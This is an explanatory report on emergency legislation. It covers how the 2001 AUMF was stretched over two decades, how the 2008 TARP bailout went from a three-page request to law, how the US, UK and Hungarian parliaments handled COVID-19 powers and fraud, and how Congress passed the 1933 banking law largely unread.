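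At a Senate hearing in 2013, Angus King, a newly elected independent from Maine, told Pentagon officials that they had used the phrase "associated forces" 13 times and that it was not in the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force (AUMF). Carl Levin, the committee's chairman, had assured the Senate in 2001 that the AUMF did not broadly authorize force against groups uninvolved in the attacks. At the hearing, he asked whether a list of the associated forces existed and whether the Pentagon would tell him when it changed.

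Congress was partly responsible for this. In December 2011, before King objected, it passed a defense act that affirmed the power to detain members of "associated forces," a phrase that does not appear in the AUMF.

The following year, President Barack Obama began bombing the Islamic State (also called ISIS) in Iraq and Syria. His administration said it already had the authority to do so, though many legal scholars and some politicians in both parties disagreed, as the Center for American Progress (2014) reported. It argued that the AUMF applied because the Islamic State had grown out of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq. But al-Qaeda's leaders had publicly disowned the group in February 2014, and the two were fighting each other. In 2015 Obama asked for a new authorization aimed at the Islamic State, but Congress did not pass one.

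Presidents have cited the AUMF for operations in at least 22 countries, though in some, such as Georgia, American troops were training local forces rather than fighting.

### The law in 2026

The AUMF remains in force, and Congress has never amended it, according to a note in the government's compilation of the statute, the *Authorization for Use of Military Force* (2001). The White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026) records no change during 2025 in the law's scope or the groups it covers. The Trump administration relied on the AUMF to hold prisoners at Guantánamo, fight the Islamic State and al-Qaeda in Iraq and Syria, and strike Islamic State sites in Nigeria on December 25, 2025. Justin Amash, a former Republican congressman, objected that the AUMF covers only the perpetrators of September 11, according to Legit.ng's *US Congressman Differ Over Trump's Unilateral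 Authority to Launch Airstrike in Nigeria*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Hits ISIS in Nigeria as Pentagon Steps Up Counterterrorism Campaign* (2026) reports that American strikes in Nigeria and Somalia continued in 2026.

The same White House report cites the president's own constitutional authority, not the AUMF, for the 2025 attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, the Houthi militia in Yemen and suspected drug boats. The phrase about pre-empting terrorism or aggression that negotiators deleted in 2001 could plausibly have covered all three. Its deletion therefore still affects the legal argument, but it did not stop the strikes. In July 2026, the House voted 214 to 208 for a resolution directing Trump to end a war with Iran, according to Roll Call's *Resolution calling on Trump to end Iran war approved in House* (2026).

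Congress has repealed older authorizations. On December 18, 2025, Trump signed a defense act that ended the 1991 authorization for the Gulf War and the 2002 one for the Iraq War. It was the first such repeal since Congress revoked the Tonkin Gulf Resolution in 1971. The House first voted to repeal the 2002 law in 2019, and Roll Call's *Congress inches toward reclaiming war powers with AUMF repeals* (2025) describes several more House votes and a 2023 bill that passed the Senate but went no further. The repeal succeeded in 2025 because both chambers put it into the annual defense bill, the House by 261 votes to 167 and the Senate by unanimous consent.

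Repeal took six years for laws that no longer supported a major military operation. Repealing the 2001 AUMF would be harder, because the government still uses it to hold prisoners and carry out strikes. In 2025, Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, and Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, introduced a repeal bill that Roll Call described as a long shot.

### Which gaps came from haste

Haste best explains why the law did not name the attackers. On September 14 members suspected bin Laden, and several said so in the House, but the government had not formally blamed anyone. Bush publicly identified al-Qaeda in a speech to Congress on September 20, two days after signing the law. Barbara Mikulski, a Maryland Democrat, had told the Senate that Congress might grant further authority once it knew more about who was responsible. Congress could have passed a second, more precise law in the 17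 days between Bush's speech and the first bombing, but the first law already gave him what he needed, so he had no reason to ask for another.

The lack of reports and conditions in the force authorization was more of a choice. Just before the vote on force, the Senate passed a bill providing $40 billion for the response to the attacks. According to the Congressional Record, the bill required quarterly reports on the money, held back $10 billion until 15 days after the White House submitted a spending plan, and made another $20 billion depend on a later act of Congress. Legislators were evidently able to write controls that week, but they left them out of the force authorization, and the House then voted down Tierney's proposal for reports. The Senate's plan to leave town did make his proposal harder to accept, since accepting it meant telling the public that the authorization would have to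 wait.

The authorization does not say where force may be used. Daschle says he refused a request to add the United States to the text, but nobody added words excluding it either. The request came minutes before the vote and no committee wrote a report, so there was no official explanation of what Congress had refused. When the dispute over wiretapping began in 2005, the main evidence was the recollection of Daschle, a senator from the opposing party.

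The speed of those three days does less to explain why the authorization was later applied to new groups and countries. In its haste, Congress let the president decide who was responsible for September 11, but the text still required some connection to the attacks. Successive administrations stretched that connection over two decades, and Congress had plenty of time to object. It endorsed part of the expansion in 2011 and did not act on Obama's request in 2015.

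By then a majority was no longer enough to impose limits the president opposed, since he could veto them. If the original text had included an end date, the president would have had to ask Congress for an extension. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has since agreed that authorizations of force should have end dates, according to Jewish Insider's *House passes 2026 defense bill, including repeal of Iraq war powers* (2025).

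## How did the 2008 bank rescue go from a three-page request to law in two weeks?

In September 2008, during a panic in the financial markets, the US Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to buy bad mortgage investments from banks. Fifteen days later, on October 3, Congress created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). Congress had authorized force in 2001 in about half that time, but in 2008 members bargained over the terms, and the House voted down the first version.

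Congress used the time to add supervision that the Treasury had not proposed, but it still left the Treasury largely free to decide what to buy. Ten days after the law passed, officials set aside the plan they had presented to Congress.

### Why the Treasury waited until September

Lehman Brothers, a large investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on Monday, September 15. The next day, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, rescued the insurer AIG. That same day, the Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund, announced that its Lehman debt was worthless. Savers use money market funds much like bank accounts, and the funds lend the cash to companies for short periods. *Crisis and Panic*, part of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's official investigation, describes how investors then fled even funds that held no Lehman debt, because they feared others would get out first.

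On Thursday, September 18, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson and Fed chairman Ben Bernanke met congressional leaders and asked for the money. Swagel (2009), in *The Financial Crisis*, recalls that Treasury staff had written down the main options in March, in an early version of the "Break the Glass" plan. Swagel, then the Treasury's assistant secretary for economic policy, and his colleagues saw little chance that Congress would agree in the spring. They thought it would act only once Paulson and Bernanke could testify that the crisis "was at the doorstep", when it might be too late. The 15 days from the September meeting to the law leave out the six months when the Treasury had a plan but did not think it worth asking Congress.

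### The three-page draft

The Treasury sent Congress its proposal early on Saturday, September 20. The U.S. Treasury's *Legislative Proposal for Treasury Authority to Purchase Mortgage-Related Assets* (2008) would have let the secretary buy mortgages and related securities from any financial institution headquartered in the United States, on whatever terms he chose. It would have capped the Treasury's holdings at $700 billion at any one time, so the Treasury could have spent more in total by selling assets and buying others. The secretary would have had to consider market stability and taxpayer protection, and to report to Congress within three months of first using the power and twice a year after that. The power to buy would have ended after two years.

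Section 8 made the secretary's decisions "non-reviewable" by any court or administrative agency. The Los Angeles Times' *Bailout tab* put the sum at 5 percent of the country's annual output and found virtually no precedent for the powers.

Neel Kashkari, who negotiated with Congress for the Treasury, later told the inquiry that officials expected only one chance to get the authority. He said they had designed it "to allow us basically to do whatever we needed to do".

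A revised draft circulated on Sunday. *Proposal to Allow Treasury to Buy Mortgage-Related Assets to Address Financial Instability* (Murphy and Webel, 2008) compared the two versions for Congress. The revised draft also let the secretary buy any other financial instrument if he consulted the Fed chairman and judged the purchase necessary for financial stability. Congress kept that clause, and the Treasury later used it for most of what it did.

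### Ten days of bargaining

Christopher Dodd, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, called the proposal "stunning and unprecedented in its scope" and complained that it lacked detail. Richard Shelby, the committee's senior Republican, said it merely wrote the Treasury's improvised approach into law. In the Congressional Record (2008), Representative Jane Harman, a California Democrat, paraphrased the proposal as "Dear Congress, please send a $700 billion blank check, love, Hank."

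By September 28 negotiators had a new draft, which Time reported was 106 pages long. The table below compares the Treasury's first text with the *Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008*, the law that created TARP.

| | Treasury draft, September 20 | Law, October 3 |
|---|---|---|
| What the Treasury may buy | Mortgages and related securities | The same, plus any other financial instrument it judges necessary for stability, after consulting the Fed chairman and notifying Congress |
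| Release of the money | $700 billion at once | $250 billion at once, $100 billion when the president certifies a need, and $350 billion 15 days after a further request unless Congress blocks it |
| Courts | No review | Review for unlawful or arbitrary decisions, with tight limits on injunctions |
| Supervision | Reports by the Treasury twice a year | Monthly reports, a special inspector general, a five-member congressional panel, a board of senior officials, and government audits |
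| Executive pay | No limits | Limits at participating companies, including on "golden parachutes" (large payments to departing executives) |
| Return for taxpayers | No requirement | Rights to buy shares in most companies that sell assets, and after five years a presidential proposal to recover any loss from the industry |
| End of the power to buy | Two years | End of 2009, or up to two years if the secretary certifies a need |

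The Treasury gave up less on judicial review than it may appear from the table. A court could issue an injunction against a purchase only if the Treasury had violated the Constitution. Even then, the order would initially be on hold, and the secretary would have three days to ask a higher court to extend the hold.

The pay limits were also fairly weak at first, and Congress rewrote them in February 2009 to bar most bonuses for top staff at the companies that had received the most money.

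The negotiators made sure Congress would learn about the Treasury's decisions quickly, but they changed less about how the Treasury would use the money. Insurance Journal (2008) reported on September 28 that the draft still left the secretary wide discretion to choose, value and price the assets.

### How older powers bought time

On September 19, the day after the request, the Treasury offered to guarantee that shares in money market funds would keep their one-dollar value. It backed the guarantee with the Exchange Stabilization Fund, which Congress had created in the 1930s to manage the dollar's exchange rate. The Fed began lending to banks so that they could buy assets from the funds. According to the inquiry, these two programs immediately slowed the run. The Securities and Exchange Commission also temporarily banned short selling of many financial stocks, which is a way of betting that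 their prices will fall.

The Fed was already lending heavily to investment banks. Over the following weekend the two largest survivors, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, became bank holding companies, which put them under the Fed's supervision. On September 29 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, agreed to help Citigroup take over Wachovia, a large failing bank. To do so, it used for the first time a legal exception for failures that threaten the whole financial system. Wells Fargo then offered to buy Wachovia without federal help, and Wachovia accepted.

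One of these measures may have been unlawful. On September 30, the day after the House defeat, the tax authorities issued a notice that let a bank buying another bank immediately write off the losses it acquired. The Treasury's inspector general later found a legitimate argument that the notice had changed the tax code, which only Congress can do. Congress repealed the notice in 2009.

Congress was more forgiving about the money market guarantee. The TARP law required the Treasury to repay the Exchange Stabilization Fund for any losses on the guarantee, but prohibited it from using the fund for such a guarantee again.

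The Fed can lend only against collateral, and the banks were also running out of capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before creditors lose anything. Borrowing gives a bank cash but no new capital. The Fed had no power to supply capital itself, so officials still needed a law.

### The defeat of September 29

The House cleared the procedural obstacles in a day. On Sunday, September 28, the Rules Committee proposed a "martial law" rule to remove the usual one-day wait (*Waiving Requirement of Clause 6(a) of Rule XIII*, Congressional Record, 2008). The House voted on the rescue on Monday.

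President George W. Bush and the leaders of both parties supported the bill, but the House rejected it by 228 votes to 205. More than two-thirds of Republicans and 40 percent of Democrats opposed it, according to PBS NewsHour's *House Rejects $700 Billion Bailout; Stocks Plummet* (2008). The Los Angeles Times' *House rejects historic rescue as markets take a record dive* reported that members who voted no most often cited public opposition to a bailout. Every House seat was up for election five weeks later.

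Share prices began falling before the vote ended. A Democratic leader walked around the chamber repeating, "The market is falling." The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, closed down 777.68 points, or nearly 7 percent, its largest point drop up to then. The broader S&P 500 index lost 8.79 percent, according to ThinkAdvisor's *House Rejects Bailout Bill* (2008).

Joe Barton, a Texas Republican who had voted no, asked when the House would vote again if he moved to reconsider. He learned that the House would have to decide on his motion immediately, and withdrew. The House then ruled out reconsideration without objection, so supporters needed a different bill.

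### What changed between the two House votes

The Senate put the rescue into a bill on insurance coverage for mental illness that the House had already passed, and approved the result on October 1 by 74 votes to 25. The House then had to vote only on whether to accept the Senate's version. It accepted on October 3, by 263 votes to 171, and President Bush signed the bill into law the same day.

The Senate's text raised the limit on federal deposit insurance from $100,000 to $250,000 per customer at each bank. This helped small banks and their customers, who had more sympathy from voters than Wall Street did. It also made bank runs less likely, because more depositors would get all their money back if their bank failed.

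The Senate also added tax measures that had little to do with the crisis. Ropes & Gray's *Economic Stabilization Act Provisions You May Have Missed* (2008) lists credits for alternative energy, extensions of many existing tax breaks, and relief from the alternative minimum tax, which was reaching more middle-income households. Bush had warned Congress on September 23 against attaching unrelated provisions, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Paulson Plan Hits Turbulence* (2008), but he signed the bill with these measures in it ten days later.

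The bill gained 58 yes votes between Monday and Friday. The provisions added to the bill probably won some of them, and the fall in share prices probably won others, since constituents who had objected to a bailout could now see losses in their own retirement accounts. Both changes happened in the same four days, so the vote totals do not show which mattered more.

### Bank shares, then carmakers

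The Treasury soon began rethinking its plan to buy mortgage assets. Nobody knew what the assets were worth, because almost nobody was trading them. If the Treasury paid the depressed market price, banks would have to admit large losses, and if it paid more, taxpayers would overpay. Working out a fair method would take time.

Buying shares in the banks was quicker and gave them capital directly. On October 13 Paulson summoned the heads of nine major financial institutions to Washington and told them that the Treasury had set aside $250 billion to buy bank shares, half of it for their companies. The clause on "any other financial instrument" gave him the authority. Ropes & Gray's note that month had already listed new bank equity among the things the Treasury could buy.

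Swagel insists that Paulson sincerely meant to buy mortgage assets when he went to Congress, and changed course because markets worsened. But he also says Congress would never have approved a request to buy bank shares. House Republicans would have refused to let the government own a large part of the banking system, and Democrats would not have passed such an unpopular bill without them. If he is right, the law's wording let the Treasury buy bank shares in October even though Congress would have refused to authorize this in September. Swagel admits that readers may find his account self-serving.

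The carmakers' case is clearer because Congress considered it separately. In December 2008 a bill to lend to them passed the House but failed in the Senate. Bush then lent General Motors and Chrysler money from TARP. The law allowed purchases only from financial institutions, but it defined these as "any institution, including, but not limited to," banks and several other kinds of financial firm. This definition was loose enough for the Treasury to argue that it covered carmakers.

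### The vote on the second half

Congress could still block the last $350 billion. Once the president sent a plan for the money, each chamber could hold a quick vote on a resolution of disapproval, which the president could veto. The spending would go ahead unless the resolution became law within 15 days, not counting the time the president spent considering it.

Bush made the request on January 12, 2009, on behalf of President-elect Barack Obama. On January 15 the Senate rejected the resolution to block the money by 52 votes to 42. The House voted 270 to 155 to block the money a week later, but the Senate vote had already settled the matter.

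If the law had required both chambers to approve the second half, a House vote like that one would have stopped it. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because by then members could vote against the bailout without risking a collapse.

The end date gave Congress less control than the staged release did. The Treasury extended its own authority into October 2010 by certifying a need, without a vote in Congress. The secretary cited specific economic problems, such as foreclosures. But the Congressional Oversight Panel (2010), which Congress had created to watch the program, concluded that the Treasury used the extension more to prolong the government's implicit guarantee of the financial system than to address those problems. In 2010 Congress cut the program's total authority to $475 billion.

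### What it cost

The Congressional Budget Office (2024) reported in its final assessment that the Treasury had paid out $444 billion, at a net cost to the government of $31 billion.

| Use | Paid out | Final result for the government |
|---|---|---|
| Capital for banks | $246 billion | Gain of $24 billion |
| AIG | $68 billion | Cost of $15 billion |
| Car industry | $80 billion | Cost of $12 billion |
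| Investment partnerships, mainly to buy mortgage securities | $19 billion | Gain of $3 billion |
| Help for homeowners facing foreclosure | $31 billion | Cost of $31 billion |

Swagel, a former Treasury official, had become the budget office's director by the time it produced this estimate. The White House budget office used similar methods and reached the same rounded total.

The bank purchases made money. The largest cost was aid to homeowners, most of which the government never meant to get back. Less than 5 percent of the money went to the partnerships, the part of the program closest to the original plan.

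Nobody could count on such a result in 2008. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate of the cost peaked at $356 billion in April 2009, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO's Latest Estimate of TARP*. Legislators who demanded supervision were responding to a possible loss much larger than the one that occurred.

### Whether the delay helped or hurt

People who think the failed vote deepened the panic point to the markets on September 29. The Dow fell nearly 500 points within minutes during the vote, and credit markets froze further, according to The Clanton Advertiser's *Stocks tumble as bailout plan fails in House* (2008).

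But passing the law did not calm the markets either. On Monday, October 6, the Dow closed below 10,000 for the first time in four years, and it fell much further that week. The gap between the interest rate banks charged each other and the rate on government debt, a common measure of fear about banks, reached a record. The Treasury did not offer the banks capital until October 13, 25 days after the request, and the House defeat can account for at most four of those days. The defeat probably did some harm, but less than the fall in share prices on the day of the vote suggests.

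The delay before the House defeated the bill is easier to justify than the delay afterward. The negotiations that ended on September 28 produced staged funding, the inspector general, the congressional panel and judicial review. Between the two House votes, the main addition useful in the crisis was a higher limit on deposit insurance. The tax breaks may have been needed to pass the bill, but they did not make TARP safer or more effective.

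Some critics doubted that there was an emergency. Treasury & Risk's *Follow the Money* (2009) pointed out that the financial system had not collapsed while Congress argued, and cited three economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis who found that banks were still lending to consumers and businesses. But total lending is an unreliable guide in a panic, because frightened companies draw on credit that banks promised them earlier. Bernanke told the inquiry that all but one of the country's most important financial institutions were at serious risk of failing. He had his own decisions to defend, but the run on money market funds was real and slowed only after the government stepped in.

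Congress had time to argue for two weeks largely because the Fed could already lend and the Treasury had found a fund to back its guarantee. Without those powers, the run on money market funds could have done great damage before the House first voted.

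## How quickly did legislatures act on COVID-19, and what did they give away?

Legislatures had weeks of warning about COVID-19, then passed some of their largest emergency laws within ten days of receiving the bills. In the last week of March 2020, the US Congress approved $2.2 trillion in economic relief, the British Parliament passed a 347-page emergency powers law, and Hungary's parliament gave the government the power to override statutes by decree, with no end date for that power.

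Haste caused two kinds of harm. In the United States, weak checks let fraudsters take public money, probably well over $100 billion. In Hungary, the government gained powers that it kept in one form or another for six years. A safeguard against one harm does little about the other, because identity checks target fraud, while end dates limit how long a government holds emergency powers.

### Three ways to count the days

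Unlike the September 11 attacks, an epidemic has no obvious starting date, so the table shows the number of days to each law from three possible starting dates.

| Counting from | US CARES Act, March 27 | UK Coronavirus Act, March 25 | Hungary's Act XII, March 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The World Health Organization's declaration of an international emergency, January 30 | 57 days | 55 days | 60 days |
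| First reported death in the country | 27 days | 20 days | 15 days |
| The government's request or bill | 10 days | 6 days | 10 days |

Most of the delay came before the executive asked the legislature for anything. The White House requested about $1 trillion on March 17, when 47 of the 57 days had already passed. According to the UK government (2020), British ministers anticipated in the action plan they published on March 3 that public bodies might need new legal powers, but they did not introduce a bill until March 19.

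The CARES Act was Congress's third aid package in a month, as Michigan Public (2020) noted. The White House asked for $2.5 billion on February 24, and 11 days later the president signed the first package, which provided $8.3 billion. The second, on paid sick leave and testing, became law on March 18. But by the time the House voted on the CARES Act, the United States had more confirmed cases than any other country.

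### The Senate deal

Senate Republicans published their draft on March 19. Democrats blocked it in cloture votes on March 22 and 23, and the two sides reached a deal early on March 25. They had argued mainly over aid to hospitals and oversight of the money. A Senate aide disputed the Democrats' account, telling Good Morning America (2020) that the plan had always included large sums for hospitals and that Democrats had really wanted a new panel with subpoena power over the administration's whole pandemic response.

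The final act created a special inspector general and a five-member congressional commission, much as the 2008 bank rescue had. Their main job was to oversee $500 billion that the Treasury could use to support large companies, states and cities. When President Donald Trump signed the act, he said he would not let the inspector general report to Congress without presidential supervision.

Senate leaders moved fast once they had a deal. The Congressional Record (2020) shows that the majority leader, Mitch McConnell, withdrew his cloture motion and got unanimous consent to take up the bill with only two amendments allowed. One was the negotiated text. The other, from the Nebraska Republican Ben Sasse, would have capped unemployment benefits at a worker's former wages, but it failed. The Senate then passed the bill 96 to 0.

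The act included direct payments to most households, loans to businesses, and aid to hospitals and state governments. It also added $600 a week to unemployment benefits until July 31 and extended them by 13 weeks, according to Roll Call.

### Massie's demand for a recorded vote

House members had been away from Washington for almost two weeks, and the House had no system for voting remotely. House leaders wanted to pass the bill by voice vote, in which the presiding officer judges whether the ayes or the noes are louder, so that only a few members would have to travel.

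Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, threatened to demand a recorded vote because he wanted every member on the record about a $2.2 trillion bill. He also objected that the Constitution required such a bill to start in the House, according to The Hill's *House passes $2 trillion coronavirus relief bill, with Trump to sign quickly* (2020). The Senate had put the relief bill's text into a 2019 House bill about a tax on health insurance, a move Massie called "voodoo". It had done the same with an unrelated House bill in 2008.

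A recorded vote needs a quorum, which was then 216 members. To stop Massie, the leaders called members back, and on Friday, March 27, enough for a quorum sat spread across the chamber and the visitors' gallery. WWAY's *House passes massive coronavirus relief package* explains that one-fifth of those present had to stand to support Massie's request. Too few did. He then objected that there was no quorum, but the presiding officer counted and found one, according to Fox News (2020). The bill had already passed by voice vote, and Trump signed it that day.

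Massie said afterwards that he had not delayed the bill, and any delay was certainly short. But he made more than 200 members travel during an epidemic, and because his demand for a recorded vote failed, there is no record of how each of them voted on one of the most expensive laws in American history.

### How much fraudsters took

The largest official fraud estimates concern unemployment benefits and small-business loans. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined a sample of unemployment benefit payments and used a statistical model to estimate total fraud. GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* estimates that fraud between April 2020 and May 2023 came to $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11 to 15 percent of all benefits paid. According to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023), the Labor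 Department objected to the sampling and said the model "likely overestimates the level of fraud". But the department did not dispute that fraud had been rampant at the start. By May 2023, states had recovered only $1.2 billion of the fraudulent payments.

The Small Business Administration (SBA) ran two loan programs. Under the Paycheck Protection Program, banks made loans that the government would forgive if employers kept paying their workers. The SBA made the other loans itself, through an older program for businesses hit by disasters. The SBA Office of Inspector General's *Report 23-09* (2023) estimated that over $200 billion, at least 17 percent of the money in the two programs, went to potentially fraudulent recipients. Investigators and banks had recovered nearly $30 billion.

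The inspector general counted loans as potentially fraudulent if they showed signs of fraud, and no court has examined most of them. The SBA estimated likely fraud at $36 billion. The true figure is hard to know, but even the SBA's estimate is more than the net cost of the 2008 bank rescue.

Congress was directly responsible for some of the weak checks. The CARES Act let many unemployed people, such as the self-employed, certify their own eligibility. It also barred the SBA from requiring tax returns for disaster loans, a ban Congress lifted only in December 2020. CBS News' *Small businesses got more than $200 billion in potentially fraudulent COVID loans* cites an SBA estimate that 86 percent of the loan fraud occurred in the programs' first nine months, which ended at about the same time as the ban. Much of the lending also happened in those months, so the timing alone does not prove that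 the ban caused the losses.

Officials also made choices of their own. Bailey DeVries, an SBA official in the next administration, said its predecessor had decided "to prioritize speed" and had weakened controls unnecessarily, according to Good Morning America. Staff of the House Committee on Small Business found that the SBA knew about many of the risks from the start and took shortcuts, hoping to recover bad payments later. The GAO had been recommending improvements to unemployment insurance since 2018, two years before the pandemic.

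Congress had good reason to hurry because laid-off workers needed money within weeks, but it gave up more safeguards than it had to. It could have required a tax return for disaster loans without delaying the vote on the bill, though the requirement might have delayed some applicants by days. Negotiators focused on supervising support for large companies, while the biggest known losses occurred in payments to individuals and small firms. The end date on the $600 supplement did not prevent those losses.

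### Britain's 347 pages in six days

Ministers introduced the Coronavirus Bill on Thursday, March 19, working partly from a draft officials had kept for an influenza pandemic. The Commons passed it through all its stages on Monday, the Lords finished on Wednesday, and it became law that day. It had 102 sections and 29 schedules, according to the New Law Journal.

The act let ministers close schools, ban gatherings and postpone elections, and let officials detain people who might be infectious. It also allowed councils to cut back their duties to provide social care, and relaxed the safeguards on admitting people to psychiatric hospitals against their will.

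A study of the debates, *Parliament, the Pandemic, and Constitutional Principle in the United Kingdom* (Grez Hidalgo, de Londras and Lock, 2022), found that Parliament had 13 hours for the UK's coronavirus bill, compared with an average of 75 hours for a government bill and more than 58 for the anti-terrorism act that followed September 11. The government had scheduled the last day just before the Easter recess, so taking more time would have delayed the law by almost a month. A minister admitted that officials had drafted the bill "on the hoof".

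In May 2020 the Crown Prosecution Service reviewed the first 44 cases brought under the UK's Coronavirus Act and found that all 44 had been wrongly charged. The power applied only to people who might be infectious, and there was no evidence that the defendants were. It is unclear whether a longer debate would have prevented these errors, but the police had almost no time to learn a complicated law.

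Most of the temporary powers were due to end after two years. Sinclair contrasts this with the Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, an existing emergency law that would have required the government to renew its powers roughly every month. Under pressure from members, ministers added a Commons vote every six months. If the Commons refused to renew the powers, the government would have 21 days to end them, according to the Institute for Government's *Legislation to manage the coronavirus pandemic* (2020).

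The Commons renewed the powers at every review, by 330 votes to 24 in September 2020, by 484 to 76 in March 2021, and without a vote in October 2021. Grez Hidalgo and his co-authors call the reviews "cosmetic at best". They blame both the government's control of the timetable and members who made little use of their chance to question the powers. Still, most of the remaining temporary powers expired in March 2022, as planned, because the two-year limit took effect without anybody having to win a vote against the government.

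### Lockdown rules made under an older law

The act affected daily life less than its length suggests. It helped ministers pay the wages of furloughed workers, expand hospital capacity and postpone local elections, and it gave the Scottish and Northern Irish governments power to impose lockdowns, according to the Institute for Government's *Coronavirus Act 2020*. But in England, ministers used the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984 to confine people to their homes.

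Under the 1984 act, ministers could bring urgent rules into force at once, but Parliament had to approve them within 28 days, not counting recesses. The first English lockdown rules took effect on March 26, the day after Parliament left for Easter. The Commons did not debate them until May 4, 39 days later, and ministers had amended them by then.

By the autumn, ministers had promised that, where possible, Parliament would vote on major national measures before they took effect. On November 4, the Commons approved a second English lockdown the day before it began. Ministers had good reason to act before a vote in March, but with more notice, Parliament could vote first without delaying the measures.

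### Hungary's law without an end date

Hungary's government declared a "state of danger" on March 11, 2020. Under the constitution, only the government can declare or end one. While it lasts, the government may issue decrees that override statutes, but in 2020 these could cover only subjects listed in a disaster law, and each decree lapsed after 15 days unless parliament agreed to extend it.

Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's government submitted a bill on March 20 to remove both limits. Opposition parties blocked the four-fifths vote needed to pass it immediately, which delayed it by about a week. Orbán's Fidesz party and its ally had two-thirds of the seats and passed the bill on March 30.

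The Hungarian National Assembly's *Act XII of 2020 on the containment of coronavirus* let the government suspend or depart from statutes by decree, as far as was necessary and proportionate to fight the epidemic. The decrees would last until the state of danger ended. Parliament could withdraw its consent earlier, but only if members of Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's majority voted against him. The act also suspended by-elections and referendums.

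Orbán did give the powers back in a narrow sense, though critics had feared he never would. On June 16, parliament voted 192 to 0 to end them. The state of danger ended two days later, and more than 150 decrees lapsed.

A second law, passed with the repeal, kept much of what the first had granted. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2022), a human rights group, found that this second law copied the broad decree power almost word for word into the permanent disaster law, so the power would return automatically whenever the government declared a state of danger. The second law also widened the government's powers in a "state of medical crisis", which the government could renew every six months without asking parliament. Decrees under a medical crisis could not, in principle, override statutes.

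The government declared a new state of danger that November. This time parliament limited its authorization to 90 days. When the 90 days ended in February 2021, the government ended the state of danger, declared another one the same day and reissued 70 decrees. Parliament then passed a further 90-day authorization and extended it three times, to the end of May 2022. Courts did little to check the government. The Constitutional Court declined to rule on three challenged decrees because they had expired before it reached them.

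On May 24, 2022, Orbán declared a state of danger over the war in Ukraine, after parliament amended the constitution to permit it. Parliament kept authorizing extensions, the last until May 13, 2026, according to DT Europe (2026). Orbán governed with emergency powers for an entire four-year term.

Viktor Orbán lost the April 2026 election to Péter Magyar, who then asked the outgoing Fidesz government to extend the state of danger until the end of May. Telex's *After six years, special legal order ends in Hungary* (2026) explains that about 160 decrees were still in force and would have lapsed overnight, including rules on fuel prices and farmers' loans. Fidesz refused, so the new parliament turned emergency decrees into ordinary law at its first sitting. After six years, the country relied on the decrees so much that even a government that wanted to end them could not simply let them lapse.

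Magyar's government has also kept a separate emergency, the "state of crisis caused by mass migration", which dates from 2016. In September 2026 it extended this emergency until December 31. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary Extends Abusive Migration State of Emergency* (2026) argues that the conditions that could justify it no longer exist.

### How many parliaments kept watch

Hungary was an extreme case, but many other legislatures also lost influence. *Legislative leadership in the time of COVID-19* (Gordon and Cheeseman, 2021) tracked 65 countries chosen to represent each continent. Between March and June 2020, 52 percent of the legislatures sat regularly, 35 percent irregularly, and 12 percent hardly or not at all. In 31 percent of the countries, the legislature had no direct oversight of the government's first response.

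Legislatures that had been weak before the pandemic usually stayed weak. Governments that declared an emergency or relied on existing laws also tended to face less scrutiny than those that asked for new legislation. The English lockdown rules fit this pattern. Even a hurried new law has the advantage that ministers at least have to explain what they want.

Ginsburg and Versteeg (2020) are more optimistic. In *The Bound Executive*, they surveyed over 100 countries and found that courts, legislatures and regional governments had all restrained national executives, contrary to the view of scholars such as Posner and Vermeule. The two studies can be reconciled, because two-thirds of legislatures in the 65-country study did oversee the first response, and a court can restrain a government even when the legislature does not. Ginsburg and Versteeg also think checks and balances work unusually well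 in a pandemic, because it moves slowly, information is scattered, and the national government needs local help. They expect executives to be freer in a security crisis.

Bolleyer and Salát tested whether populism in government explained the weakening of parliaments in France, Germany, Hungary, Italy, Switzerland and the United Kingdom up to spring 2021. They found that parliaments' formal powers shrank more under unified executives, which have few internal checks, than under governments that included a major populist party. Six countries are too few to settle the question, particularly as Hungary's government under Orbán was both populist and unified.

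In Canada, by contrast, Justin Trudeau's government lacked a majority. Its first relief bill would have let the finance minister raise taxes without parliamentary approval. *Pandemic Parliaments* recounts that the opposition sharply cut back that power. The bill still became law on March 25, the same day as Britain's.

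## What happens when members vote on a bill they have not read?

On March 9, 1933, the House of Representatives passed a law to reopen the nation's banks after a clerk read it aloud once. In October 2001, shortly before the vote, House leaders replaced the text of an anti-terrorism bill that a committee had approved unanimously. The banking law worked within weeks, but one of its clauses gave presidents wartime economic powers in peacetime for 44 years. A section of the 2001 law later became the legal basis for a secret program that collected Americans' telephone records in bulk.

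### One afternoon in March 1933

Depositors had been pulling cash out of banks for a month when Franklin Roosevelt became president on March 4. He ordered every bank in the country closed from Monday, March 6, until midnight on Thursday. Congress met at noon that Thursday.

The House had not yet adopted rules or formed committees. The majority leader, Joseph Byrns, asked for unanimous consent to debate the bill for 40 minutes and allow no amendments. Bertrand Snell, the Republican leader, said that as far as he knew the bill was not in print. He did not object, saying that "the house is burning down" and that the president had told them how to put out the fire.

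The Congressional Record (1933) shows that the House could make little use of members who knew the subject. Robert Luce, a Massachusetts Republican who had worked on banking law for years, told his colleagues he could not advise them. Less than four hours earlier he had filed his own bill to let banks issue preferred stock, and he learned from the clerk's reading that the government's bill did the same. Louis McFadden, who led the debate for the Republicans, called the government's bill a "dictatorship over finance". The House passed it without a recorded vote.

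Senators were only slightly better off. A committee had the bill for part of the afternoon and changed nothing. According to the Senate pages of the Congressional Record, the majority leader could not find enough copies for everyone, and Huey Long of Louisiana complained that he had been trying all night and all day to find out what was in it. Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan voted for a text he had first seen two hours earlier. The Senate passed the bill by 73 votes to 7. Roosevelt signed it that night, little more than an hour after Congress finished with it, according to a press report titled *President's Dictation*.

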